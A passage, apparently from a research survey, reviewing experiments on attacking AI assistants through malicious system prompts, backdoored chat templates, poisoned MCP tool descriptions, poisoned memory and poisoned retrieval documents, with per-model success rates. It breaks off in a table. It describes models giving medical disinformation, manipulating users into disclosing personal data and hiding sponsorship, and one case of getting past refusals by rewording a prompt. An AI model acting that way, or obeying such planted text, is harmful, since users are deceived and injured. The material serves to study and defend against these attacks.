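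A hidden edit to a system prompt therefore looks like a weak way for an attacker to change political opinions. It is probably more effective when users ask their own questions and act on the answers immediately. If a user asks for a hotel in Rotterdam, for example, one answer shaped by the altered prompt may be enough to influence which hotel they book.

### False medical advice

Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, gave five models system instructions to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal and scientific tone. They did this through the models' APIs, which developers use to connect their applications to a model and set its system prompt. They then asked each model ten health questions, twice each.

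GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 of their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. The false claims included that HIV spreads through the air, that certain diets cure cancer and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Modi and colleagues also found they could set up a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT. Ten questions is a small sample, but four models failed every time, so a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion for models of that generation.

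The same group later audited six consumer chatbots, which Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. Over four days in November 2025 they sent each product 90 requests for health disinformation. A third asked for it directly, a third asked the chatbot to play a character and a third presented the request as fiction. These are the numbers of requests, out of 30 of each type, that produced disinformation:

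| Product and model | Direct | In character | As fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

The audit and the earlier experiment tested different things, so ChatGPT's zeros in the audit don't show that OpenAI fixed the problem behind GPT-4o's 20 out of 20. The audit's researchers asked for false text as users, whereas in the earlier experiment the user wanted the truth and the false answers were ordered in the system prompt. A chatbot that refuses to write propaganda for its user may still mislead patients when the instruction comes from the system prompt, which ranks above user messages, and the audit didn't test for this.

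Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, yet Copilot produced disinformation 60 times out of 90 and ChatGPT never did. Part of this difference may come from the filters and instructions that each company adds around the model, although the model versions also differed. A developer who connects through an API may not get the same protection.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) scripted six-turn consultations for 12 medical situations and ran each three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. At the third turn, software added text to the patient's message that the patient could not see, promoting an unsuitable treatment. Because the text arrived in the patient's message, this was prompt injection, and the text had the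 authority of a user. For the most dangerous treatments, it cited invented guidelines and studies.

The models recommended the treatment at the next turn in 102 of 108 consultations, compared with 4 of 108 when nothing was inserted. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108. Some of it was fairly mild, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman every time. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times.

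Lee and colleagues then repeated the thalidomide case on stronger models, simulating malicious code in the patient's browser that changed the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the dangerous recommendation in all five of their runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Fifteen runs of one scenario cannot give a reliable failure rate, but they do show that the larger models of late 2025 could fail even when the right answer was clear, and that an attacker did not need the system prompt's authority to cause this.

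### Drawing personal data out of users

These experiments damaged the answers but did not test for leaks. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025, USENIX Security) tested one kind of data loss, in which the chatbot gets the information from the user instead of from the company's files.

The experiment was a randomised trial with 502 people, each of whom chatted with one of 12 chatbots. The researchers made the 12 by combining four system prompts with three open-weight models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The prompts worked as follows:

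- **Benign.** An ordinary prompt for a conversational assistant, with no instruction to collect anything.
- **Direct.** The chatbot openly asks for personal information at every turn.
- **User-benefit.** It answers the user's request first, and then asks.
- **Reciprocal.** It answers, responds with sympathy, shares short stories about other people's experiences, promises confidentiality, and asks along the way.

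Participants learned the study's purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. The study measured how many pieces of personal information each conversation contained. A program counted them using a list of 103 categories, from age and hobbies to credit card numbers. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results closely matched the program's.

All three altered prompts drew out significantly more personal information than the benign one. The researchers also tested an ordinary web form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. 24% of people filled in anything on the form, while more than 90% of those who talked to the altered chatbots disclosed something.

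The best strategy depends on what the attacker wants. The direct and user-benefit prompts drew out the most personal details, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal prompt drew out fewer. But people noticed when chatbots were pushier. One wrote that the chat felt like an interrogation, and many gave false or incomplete answers. The researchers compared the chats with profiles held by the recruitment site and could prove that 40 people had lied. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot and four to a reciprocal one.

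People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one, and were about as unlikely to say they had given it false information. Zhan and colleagues therefore conclude that it is clearly the best approach. That seems right for an attacker who needs accurate data or wants people to keep coming back, but the blunt approach may still work better for collecting ages and home countries in bulk. The count of disclosures doesn't show which approach is better, because it gives a hobby the same weight as a health condition, and the most common disclosures were fairly harmless, such as age, hobbies and country.

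The largest model, Llama 3 70B, drew more information out of users than the two smaller models did, but users also complained more that it asked for too much. Mistral 7B tended to stop following its instructions after the opening exchanges and just answer questions. As in the maths experiments, a model that was better at following its prompt did more harm when given a bad prompt.

The trial applies to an attacker who runs the chatbot and can read every conversation. An intruder who changed only the prompt of the freight company's assistant might get Dana to type her home address, but would still need a way to read it.

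### Whether obedience is a flaw

Developers train models to follow the system prompt, so a critic could fairly say that these experiments show the training working. The objection is strongest against Li and colleagues' results, in which a model told to be wrong scored 0.8%. A teacher might want a chatbot to behave this way so that pupils can correct its solutions. On this view, the fault lies with whoever let an attacker edit the prompt rather than with the model.

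But developers accept that some limits should hold whoever writes the prompt. OpenAI ranks its most serious prohibitions above any operator instruction. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, also protects users against operators. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot explain why, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should never manipulate users against their own interests or deceive them in ways that could cause real harm.

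By that standard the health experiment found a real failure. The questioners were asking in good faith, the false answers could injure them, and no honest operator needs a chatbot that tells patients to replace antibiotics with garlic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the same kind of instructions as the other models but gave disinformation less than half the time, which is evidence that obedience alone doesn't explain the results. In the privacy trial, all the models initially refused when the researchers told them to collect personal information. The researchers overcame that safeguard only by changing how they worded the system prompt.

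In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version of this conflict on newer models. They gave 23 models a system prompt for a flight-booking assistant that encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The prompt was worded as a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying. Even so, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

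Putting the user's money first did not guarantee that a model would disclose sponsorship. In another test, the user had already chosen an airline. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 89% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tested sponsors whose products would probably harm the user, such as predatory lenders, and GPT-5.1 recommended them in 71% of cases.

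Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on 12 models, including open-weight ones released in 2026. When the prompt told the assistant to promote its sponsors, the ten open-weight models promoted payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of their trials. These figures come from a simple word search, which would also count a reply that warned against payday loans. Maier and colleagues estimated that error at below 2% after reading 30 replies, which is too few for such a precise estimate, but the true rate of promotion is almost certainly high.

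They also found that users could defend themselves in the flight test by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the ten open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. User reminders gave no such protection in Li and colleagues' study. This is probably because the sponsorship prompt only nudged the model and didn't conflict with a request for a table, while Li and colleagues' prompt explicitly required the wrong result. The table defense also works only if users suspect something or are in the habit of asking for tables.

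Limits of this kind can stop a model from harming users in ways that no honest operator would want, but they help much less when an honest operator might have written the same instruction as the attacker. The freight company might tell its assistant to prefer one hotel chain because it negotiated a discount, and an intruder might add the same line to earn a commission. The model cannot distinguish the two cases, so protection against that change has to come from controlling who can edit the prompt.

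## Experiments on model files, tool descriptions and memory

Even if the freight company's IT department locked the assistant's system prompt against all editing, the assistant would still read text from a downloaded model file, descriptions written by the makers of its tools, and notes it saved weeks earlier. Researchers have planted instructions in all three places and measured how often models followed them.

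### Chat templates in downloaded models

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers usually downloads it as a package. One widely used format, GGUF, stores the model's parameters, token vocabulary and chat template in a single file. The template runs on every call and assembles the messages into the text the model reads. Template languages allow the conditions, loops and text operations that features such as tool use need, so a template can do much more than format messages.

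The file often comes from someone other than the model's developer. Developers tend to release full-size parameters, and volunteers compress them so they run on smaller machines, then upload the result to a public site such as Hugging Face. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who takes one of these files, changes only the template and uploads it again. The attacker needs no access to the model's training or to the victim's computers.

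The altered template contains a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Let *T*(*m*) be the text that the honest template produces from a conversation *m*, let *τ* be a trigger phrase and let *π* be the attacker's instruction. The altered template *T′* then produces

*T′*(*m*) = *π* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains *τ*,

*T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise.

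When the trigger appears, the altered template labels the attacker's instruction as system text and places it before the operator's own prompt. Without the trigger, the altered and original templates produce exactly the same text, so testing the model's behaviour cannot reveal the change unless the tester happens to use the trigger. The attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims already type, such as a polite request for precision. The added code takes fewer than ten lines, and some templates have hundreds.

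Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions: an honest or an altered template, with or without the trigger. The planted instruction called for plausible wrong answers. Accuracy averaged 90% with the honest template and 15% with both the altered template and the trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two points on average. The errors were small and fluent. For example, one model said the inventor Nikola Tesla moved to the United States in 1881 instead of 1884.

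| Model | Accuracy, honest template | Accuracy, altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

Within the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, the larger models followed the planted instruction more completely. This fits the earlier experiments on system prompts, in which models that were better at following instructions did more harm when the instructions were bad. The clearest exception was Qwen3 4B, which still answered two-thirds of the questions correctly.

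A second test tried to make the models include a link of the attacker's choosing. On average, they included it in 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the page code that readers don't see, and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger. The 67% figure is probably less exact than it looks, because all 18 models' scores for encoded links are multiples of 20%, which would be unlikely if each score came from 100 independent questions.

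The backdoor also worked on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model file. Fogel and colleagues tried only three of the 18 models on all four engines, but the others would probably give the same result because each engine runs the template before the model processes anything.

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot, so the researchers also tested three small models on two sets of simulated agent tasks, for a total of 3,868 runs including controls. In AgentDojo, which covers banking, office work, chat and travel, the triggered template made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's action in 69% of runs, Mistral 8B in 61% and Qwen3 8B in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In Agent Security Bench, where the attacker tries to make the agent choose a planted tool, Mistral 8B chose it in 83% of runs, GPT-OSS-20B in 34% and Qwen3 8B in 16%. But GPT-OSS-20B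 chose the planted tool in 17% of runs even with a clean template, so the backdoor accounts for only about half of its 34% rate.

Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3 8B's low AgentDojo score to its long reasoning rather than caution. In 28% of the failed attacks, it reached its output limit before acting, and in 15% it miscopied the attacker's account number. In about 46%, however, it reasoned about the user's task and did not pursue the planted instruction, which protected the user whatever the cause. The comparison was also uneven because the other two models received an instruction with the tool call's details already filled in. All three models are far smaller than those behind the leading commercial agents. In small demonstrations on a shopping agent and a coding agent, each running on a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model, the attack succeeded in all nine triggered runs.

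The template in *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to every conversation, telling the model to give a certain answer if the text contains the trigger. Because the model has to check for the trigger itself, it processes the instruction even when the trigger is absent, which can disrupt ordinary tasks. On a spam-detection task, Mistral Small's accuracy on clean messages fell from 77% to 52%, although most models changed little. The design of Fogel and colleagues avoids this problem because the template's own code checks for the trigger.

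*BadTemplate* tested whether an attacker could make six open-weight models sort texts into a chosen category. With a one-word trigger, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's answer for more than 99% of film reviews, which had two categories, but for only 36% of product reviews, which had six. Some of the texts already belonged to the attacker's category, so an accurate model that ignored the attack would still give that answer 50% of the time with two categories and 17% with six. Phi-3.5's rate of 47% on film reviews is therefore no evidence that the attack worked on that model.

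Wang and colleagues also report success rates of 91% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They could not alter the templates on those services, so they put the instruction in the system prompt. The results confirm that these models follow their system prompts but do not show that anyone could attack them through a template.

Many people might be exposed. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories containing GGUF files, according to Fogel and colleagues. This figure counts repositories that could contain an altered template, not ones known to contain one. Their more than 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so reviewing every template looks feasible. But when the researchers briefly uploaded altered files, the site's scanners raised no warning. Hugging Face told them in June 2025 that it did not consider this a vulnerability in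 its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust. Asking another model to read the template did not help much either. GPT-4o examined 40 of the *BadTemplate* templates five times each and never flagged 35 of them.

The attack works only if the victim downloads the altered file and runs it with the template it contains, and somebody then uses the trigger. People who use ChatGPT or Claude are not exposed to this attack, because the companies running those services supply the template themselves.

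### Tool descriptions

The freight company's assistant uses its email program based on a description written by the program's maker. Many applications obtain such descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to tools. The application connects to a server, a program that offers one or more tools. The server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and notes on the information the tool needs. The application copies this into the context, usually before the user has asked for anything.

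The model has to treat tool descriptions as guidance because they specify when to use each tool and what input to give it. An instruction planted in a description therefore appears among text that the model is supposed to act on. Whoever runs the server can write the instruction and change it later.

The model also reads every description before it chooses a tool. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), one tool's description can therefore change how the model uses another, even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. Suppose the freight company adds a currency converter with a doctored description. When Dana asks the assistant to email a colleague, it might use the genuine email program but enter a stranger's address. Dana could easily miss this, because all but one of the applications in that study showed short summaries of tool calls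 and collapsed the details by default.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the first large test of this attack, *MCPTox*. They added poisoned descriptions to 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and ran 1,348 cases on 20 model configurations. An attack counted as successful if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with one of the genuine tools. The average success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3 14B with reasoning switched off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Switching reasoning on raised the rate by 22 to 35 percentage points across the four sizes of Qwen3.

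Models rarely recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Attempts to change a detail of an action the user had requested, such as an email's recipient, succeeded 46.7% of the time, more often than attempts to add a separate action. Users are also least likely to spot a changed detail, because the assistant appears to be doing what they asked.

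The position of the text mattered too. MCPTox reports that instructions written for tool results succeeded 0.1% of the time on Qwen3 8B when placed in tool descriptions, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. The paper suggests that a tool result is the newest text in the context and seems to call for a response, while a description is background that the model ignores unless it is clear when it applies. A model's score on ordinary prompt injection tests may therefore be a poor measure of its resistance to poisoned descriptions.

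MCPTox used models that are now old, and it counted the calls a model attempted without running them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the tools for real. They planted a secret in a folder, set up a server to play the attacker's, and gave agents harmless tasks while a malicious MCP server was connected. They tested 18 models with 45 attacks in 12 frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. More than half of the attacks used the tool description, and the rest used other text the server supplies. Overall, 22.9% succeeded, with very large differences between models:

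| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newest Claude models did far better than the previous generation, so training can evidently reduce this weakness a great deal. But Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2, so newer models are not always safer. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway. The study tested Google's Gemma 3 but not its much larger Gemini models.

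The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none of the 12 checked descriptions for instructions. A framework called AG2 had a rate of only 4.6%, but mainly because it seldom completed the calls that the attacks needed.

The attacks counted as successful varied in severity. The secret reached the researchers' server in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, or about 3% of all completed tests. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. Most of the rest were calls to tools on the malicious MCP server, which recorded each call but did not pass it on. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained, so 3% is probably too low an estimate of theft.

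Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in the newer study. The two benchmarks used different attacks and defined success differently. A model can also score well by handling tools badly, because an attack fails if the agent never completes the call. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to whether models have improved. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) is a fairer comparison because it ran the same attacks on older and newer models. For five attacks that relied mainly on how a tool was described, average success fell by 0 to 18 percentage points. Two attacks that exploited the protocol itself still worked 94% and 100% of the time on the newer models.

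An attack can succeed without interrupting the user's work. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) ran 32 poisoned-tool cases on eight models. In the command execution and code injection tests, agents completed the user's own request at least 96% of the time. On GPT-4o, the attacks in those two groups succeeded 98% and 100% of the time, so a user would nearly always have received the expected result while the agent also did what the attacker wanted.

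### Memory and standing instruction files

Greshake and colleagues noted that an instruction planted in a web page or email can outlast its session if it reaches the assistant's memory. The assistant, or a separate program that monitors the conversation, selects what to save. In a later session, the system adds to the context either all saved notes or only those that seem relevant to the new request. By then the original page or email is no longer in the context, and the note may look like something the user once said.

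An attack through memory therefore has to pass three stages, and its overall chance of success is

Pr(stored) × Pr(retrieved, if stored) × Pr(acted on, if retrieved).

Studies differ in how much access they give the attacker. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who sends the agent queries. The attack, called MINJA, gets the agent to save misleading records of those queries, which then affect its answers to other users. The researchers report a high success rate across several agents. The attack works only if the agent uses one user's records when it answers another, so Dana's assistant would be safe from this version if it kept each employee's notes separate.

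Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, assumed that the attacker controls only a document the user gives to the assistant, cannot see the assistant's memory and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker plants text in the document to try to make the assistant save a false note about the user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants files uploaded to a certain address. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that it had found commercial attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

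The researchers paired realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false notes. Most of the notes concerned preferences or beliefs, and 200 concerned actions an agent should take. For the later stages, they put notes into each model's memory themselves, so that a model that seldom saved them could still be tested on enough cases. The last two columns below cover only notes about actions that the system had retrieved.

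| Model | Saved false preference or belief | Saved false note about actions | Acted on it in a related task | Acted on it in an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |

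Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better than the other models at refusing to save a dangerous note, but it still acted on such a note in 60% of related tasks. Across all three stages (saving, retrieving and acting on the note), attacks on related agent tasks succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks on unrelated tasks succeeded at most 5% of the time, because the system seldom retrieved the note and the model seldom acted on it when it did. A false note about file uploads would therefore threaten Dana mainly when Dana asked the assistant to export a file.

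These rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved false preferences 99.8% of the time when it managed its own memory, but only 75% of the time when a separate program decided what to keep. The rate also fell when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to GPT-5.5 the way Claude or Gemini products do. They then tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each saved the false note in 24 of 25 attempts. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but it does not measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

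A planted note that affects one later task may not affect the next 30. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted text over long series of tasks. They added the text once, to a tool result in the first session, then let an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary work. They repeated this with five memory systems. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack that required the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, and so would fail on any system that removes duplicates.

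With a simple planted text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 14.5% to 45.7% of the series, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the text for each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%. Even the refined text affected a smaller share of individual tasks, 9% to 46%. The attack failed at different stages in different memory systems. Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session, kept the simple text in only 61% of cases. Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of relationships, nearly always kept the text but returned it in only a third of later sessions.

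The planted text also spread, because when an agent acted on a planted note, the memory system could save a record of that action as a new note containing the same instruction. With the refined text and a memory system called A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted material retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting the original note might therefore not stop the attack.

A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack, because more notes competed for retrieval. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary sessions, the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with a system called Letta. These figures are probably closer to what a long-time user would face. Even so, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the series with Memora, the most vulnerable system.

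Making an agent's memory more useful may also make it less safe. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes more readily helps agents with long tasks but also exposes them to more poisoning. The results of Yang and colleagues fit this. In their test with a long history, the two systems that best answered questions about old conversations, Memora and A-MEM, were also the two in which planted text most often reached a later task. But five systems are too few to establish a general rule.

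Standing instruction files resemble memory without the retrieval stage. A coding agent may load a file of project rules at the start of every session, so anyone who can edit the file, or get a change to it accepted, can put text into all of those sessions. The memory experiments did not test such files, but Letta is a partial comparison because it keeps some of its memory permanently in the context. When a series of tasks mixed different kinds of work and began without a long history, the planted text still affected about 15% of Letta's tasks more than 30 sessions later, while its effect faded in the other four systems. An instruction file would probably behave more like Letta, since its text is loaded whether or not it matches the user's question.

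### How the three carriers compare

| Carrier | Access the attacker needs | How long the text lasts | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Publishing a model file that the victim downloads | As long as the victim uses the file | Someone who reads the template or compares it with the developer's original |
| Tool description | Running a tool server that the victim connects | As long as the tool stays connected | A developer who reads the full description, or a user who checks the details of each tool call |
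| Memory or instruction file | A document or tool result the assistant reads, a user account if the memory is shared, or editing rights to the file | Until someone deletes the text and any copies | A user who reviews the saved notes, or a colleague who reviews changes to the file |

Better training is likely to help more with tool descriptions and memory than with chat templates. A model can learn to distrust requests for secret files in tool descriptions, and the newest Claude models mostly do. But an altered template puts its text under the system marker, where a well-trained model gives it the most authority. In the template experiments, the larger models in a family usually followed this text more often. Those experiments used open-weight models of modest ability, so a stronger model might still refuse the most harmful instructions, even under the system marker.

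## Experiments that poison what a model retrieves

Unlike an altered chat template, which reaches the model in every conversation, a document planted in the freight company's archive reaches it only if the search retrieves that document. The document must then change what the model does. Many experiments skip retrieval by giving the model the planted text directly, so their results can be misleading about the danger.

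### From question to context

The search compares the vector for Dana's question with the vectors for passages cut from the company's files. An embedding model, separate from the model that writes the answer, produces these vectors. According to Mu and colleagues, passage length is a compromise because a long passage can obscure its main point and a short one can lose its meaning.

Let *E*(*q*) be the vector for question *q* and *E*(*d*) the vector for passage *d*. The usual cosine score is

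sim(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*) / (‖*E*(*q*)‖ ‖*E*(*d*)‖).

It then puts the *k* highest-scoring passages into the context. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls this step top-*k* retrieval. Most of the experiments below used a *k* of 3 or 5.

Suppose *k* is 5 and the five best genuine passages for Dana's question score 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.73 and 0.70. A planted passage that scores 0.72 would be retrieved in place of the one that scores 0.70, but a planted passage that scores 0.69 would not be retrieved, so it would have no effect whatever it contains.

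Commercial systems often rely on more than vector similarity. Mu and colleagues describe hybrid search, which combines vectors with keyword matching, as the mainstream approach. Many systems also use a reranker to reorder the first results. An attack tuned only to vector similarity may fail against either.

A planted passage therefore succeeds with probability

Pr(success) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(effect, if retrieved).

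In an invented example, the search finds the passage for 60% of relevant questions and the model acts on it in 5% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% of the time. The success rate would also be 3% if the search found the passage for only 3% of relevant questions and the model always obeyed it, but the company would need a different remedy. A study that assumes the search finds the passage measures only how often the model obeys it, and would report 5% in the first case and 100% in the second.

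An attacker can plant a falsehood, such as a wrong hotel limit, for the model to use as fact, or a command for it to follow. Falsehoods are more likely to be retrieved, because a false statement about hotel limits naturally resembles a question about them, whereas a command to send out the payroll file does not. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents also does little against falsehoods, since the model is supposed to take facts from documents.

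### Planted falsehoods

Later work on planting falsehoods followed the approach in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five short texts to the document store. The attacker cannot see the store or query the model that answers. Each text has one part that resembles the question, so that the search finds it, and another that states the false answer as fact.

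The researchers tested 100 factual questions on each of three public collections, which held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave similar results. The millions of legitimate documents offered little protection because the system retrieves only the few texts closest to the question.

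Zou and colleagues also tried texts that met only one of the two conditions. These are the results with PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, a collection based on Wikipedia:

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
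| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

The first two rows show that neither condition is enough on its own. The third row matters more for ordinary misinformation. A plain false statement, with nothing added to help the search find it, still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, and every time on another collection. Somebody could therefore poison a system without technical skill, or even by accident.

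The 97% success rate depends on a setting that favors the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so nearly everything the model read about the question came from the attacker. Zou and colleagues reported 97% for a small Llama 2 model with five planted texts, but a 2026 comparison by Chang, Bao and colleagues found that the same method succeeded 58% of the time with one planted text on this collection and model. The attacker also has to guess the question in advance, which is easier for "What is the hotel limit?" than for most questions staff ask.

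Measured success rates also depend on how replies are scored. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so a reply that mentioned it only to reject it would also count. When they read the replies themselves, the rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%, so the error was small. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) scores mentioning the false answer separately from endorsing it, and also checks whether the model still endorses it after three rewordings of the question.

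Later attacks needed fewer poisoned texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier methods. Tran and colleagues describe UniC-RAG, which uses a small shared set of texts to affect the answers to many questions, although its success depends on how well the attacker predicts what people will ask.

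### Getting a planted command retrieved

Studies of planted commands have often guaranteed that the assistant would retrieve the attacker's text. In some, the text is in the latest email, which the user asks the assistant to answer. In others, the store contains only the planted document. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), Chang and colleagues set out to test whether planted text is retrieved without that guarantee.

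The researchers used 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, on subjects such as finance, medicine and news. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one document containing a command to give a fixed answer. The search never ranked the planted document among the top five results in any collection. Studies that assumed such documents would be retrieved had greatly overstated the threat from an attacker who simply leaves a command in a large collection.

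The researchers then added a short string of words solely to make the search more likely to retrieve the document. A program generated thousands of random strings, used the embedding model to measure how close each one brought the document to the question, and concentrated on the words that scored best. The attacker needed no access to the other documents or to any model's internal workings. With a commercial embedding model from OpenAI, this cost about $0.21 per question.

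With 5 to 10 added tokens, the search almost always retrieved the planted document in seven of the 11 collections. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens to exceed an 80% retrieval rate in most cases. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-closest genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. The freight company's archive would therefore be most exposed on questions that its own documents answer poorly.

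An attacker also needs a good guess at which embedding model the target uses. Strings built with a small open-weight model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while those built with OpenAI's model worked better on other models, with an average success rate of 74% across the models tested.

Chang and colleagues next tested the whole process, from question to answer, with 11 open-weight models on the 11 collections. They counted an attack as successful only if the system gave the attacker's fixed answer after they poisoned the collection but not before. One planted document was enough to control most models on nearly all collections, often close to 100% of the time. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than versions without that training, and larger models were no safer.

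To test agents, the researchers used real emails from the energy company Enron. They chose one employee, generated ten questions that this person might ask, and planted one malicious email per question. The agent could search the emails, send new ones, read the contact list and run code. It often reworded the question before searching, which made retrieval harder to predict. The attacker's added words still got the malicious email into the top five search results in at least 98% of cases.

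The table compares the usual shortcut, in which the planted text is already in the context, with the strongest version of the full attack, which also repeated the user's question.

| Attacker's aim | GPT-4o, retrieval assumed | GPT-4o, full process | GPT-4o-mini, retrieval assumed | GPT-4o-mini, full process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
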